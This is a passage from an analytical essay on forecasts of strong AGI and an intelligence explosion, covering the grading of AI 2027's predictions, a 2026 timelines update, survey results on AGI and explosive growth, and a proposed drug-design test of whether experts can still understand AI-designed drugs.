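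The overlap limits what anyone can learn from adoption figures. If businesses take up AI gradually until 2028, that would fit both forecasts, because neither group expects radical economic change before strong AGI. Faster growth in computer-assisted work wouldn't distinguish them either, unless it was very fast. The joint statement calls for new measures that could distinguish the two futures in advance. A promising one would be how much real-world use a new model needs before it becomes reliable at an unfamiliar job, since the two chains differ at that step.

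By November 2025, when the statement appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030. Eli Lifland's was 2035 and Thomas Larsen's was 2033. These dates are still much sooner than "decades" away, but the forecasters were willing to move them later as well as earlier.

### Grading a forecast against its own schedule

*AI 2027* contains many checkable figures, which its authors graded in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each figure, they calculated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, so a score of 50% would mean half the pace. They put overall progress at roughly 65%.

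Some of the scenario's predictions were much more accurate than others. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. It also predicted valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out and at $500 billion in October.

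The 65% depends on how the graders combined these results. They averaged within each category before averaging the categories, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The predictions also don't all matter equally to the chain. Second Thoughts objected that the most important one concerns how much AI speeds up the development of its own software, and that this speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The graders attribute the shortfall mainly to having overestimated the speed-up at the start, but that still means the laboratories began with less help from AI than the scenario assumed.

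If the 65% pace had continued, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders also expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This slower growth is a form of friction, and it delayed the projected end of the transition by about a year.

One of the scenario's authors told Second Thoughts that stories about firms struggling to integrate AI deserved little weight compared with the growth in AI companies' revenue. A separate survey of forecasts for 2025 lends this some support. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as partly a way to track the world view behind *AI 2027*. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated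 the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. In that year, at least, customers spent more than forecasters expected, even though the models improved more slowly than expected. But revenue measures what customers pay, and a firm can pay for a tool long before the tool changes what the firm produces.

### The August 2026 update

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate of the world's pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, and Kokotajlo used 75%. At that pace, their "automated coder" milestone would arrive in mid-2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

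They also forecast this milestone in three other ways, from the length of programming task that AI can complete, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the last of these. Let u be the speed-up, so that u is 2 when programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it. The simple version of their method assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a doubling time of five months and an automated coder at u = 20, which gives

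months remaining = 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)).

The answer depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured well:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Months remaining | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging, but they conceded that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Each of them also adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland moved his dates later, partly because AI companies might run short of useful data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

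Friction from customers affects only the revenue method, and only indirectly, by holding down the revenue that the forecasters extrapolate. The formula for programmers' speed-up does not include hospitals, regulators or voters. Since August the forecasters have also clarified that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. The forecast therefore excludes, by definition, much of the resistance that critics of the singularity rely on. Someone who thinks governments will intervene can accept all the forecast's numbers and still expect a later date.

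In November, after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving faster, the group said in the title of an update that the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 "after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry" about this. The magazine also reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

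Kokotajlo has moved his dates both later and earlier. In early 2026 his median for the automated coder was 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, but a forecast that can move by a year in a few months is a poor basis for plans that need an exact date.

In *AI 2040*, the same group's preferred scenario, the United States and China agree to ban a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the scenario, write that the economic growth rate would still roughly double every year. A growth rate that started at 3% would then pass 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, within four years. These forecasters think of a slowdown as a delay in superintelligence, and even then they give slow adoption little role.

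### Asking about ability, and asking about growth

Most surveys about advanced AI ask when a machine will be able to do something. One machine in a laboratory could meet that condition while the economy stayed the same.

The forecasting website Metaculus has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive, and neither depends on whether anyone buys the system. The easier question, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, score well on a school mathematics exam, answer questions about ambiguous sentences and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the harder one, on the "first general AI", the system must also pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on programming problems and exams in many subjects. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median date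 of August 2028 for the easier milestone, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more demanding standard, AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are at least 15 years later than the forecast for the harder Metaculus milestone, but the gap can't be attributed to disagreement alone because the definitions differ so much. A system might pass every Metaculus test and still be worse at running a hospital than a good human manager.

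Wording can matter even more than this. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption should not account for the gap.

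Forecasters are much more cautious about explosive growth than about AGI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave about a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI existed. The median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by then was about 3%. If explosive growth required AGI, these figures would put its chance, given AGI, at about 4%. This estimate is rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, and the forecasts predate ChatGPT. Even so, the superforecasters evidently didn't think that AGI would usually lead to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu, who put widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even odds, disagree with them mainly about economics.

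*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same institute, reports forecasts for the American economy by economists, AI experts and superforecasters. The economists' median growth forecasts stayed in the low single digits even in a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. The respondents disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Economists have seen many technologies fall short of growth forecasts, but none of those technologies could do most jobs, so their experience is weaker evidence about this scenario than about ordinary software.

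Some evidence suggests that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo described what he expected AI to be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, his opponents in the debate, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes, for example, that the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected did not happen. One forecaster's essay proves little, but Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably conclude from it that social effects depend on how people respond to a technology, so its designers can't predict them from the technology alone.

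### A question about comprehension

None of these surveys or forecasts covers whether people will still be able to understand the technology, so a singularity under the incomprehension definition could happen without changing their results.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the idea of AGI is so imprecise that people might not know whether someone had built it, even afterwards. The question "Will AI become incomprehensible by 2035?" is imprecise in the same way. Any version of the definition that sets a date must specify the observers and how long they have to study. A question that forecasters could settle must also specify what help the observers may use and what they must do to show that they understand.

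Drug design offers a practical test, because a chemist who understands why a drug works should be able to predict how changing the molecule will affect it. Suppose organizers pick 20 drugs at random from those that AI designed in a given year. For each one, they make two altered versions, only one of which still works in the laboratory. Five specialists get six months with the drug and the AI's best explanation of it, but may not consult an AI. They must then agree on which version works. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more of the 20 right only about 2% of the time, so 15 would be a sensible pass mark. The forecast question would be whether the specialists will score below 15 in 2035.

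The organizers would also need to run the test on 20 drugs that people designed. If the specialists failed on those too, either the test would be too hard or medicine would be as poorly understood as it was when doctors first used anaesthetics. If they failed only on the machine's drugs, that would be much better evidence of a loss of comprehension. The question would still address only Vinge's milder claim.

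To test the effect of friction, the organizers could draw one sample from all the drugs AI had designed and another from the drugs patients were already taking. Better scores on the second sample would suggest that slow approval was giving specialists time to catch up, as slow installation did for the engineers in the electricity-grid example.
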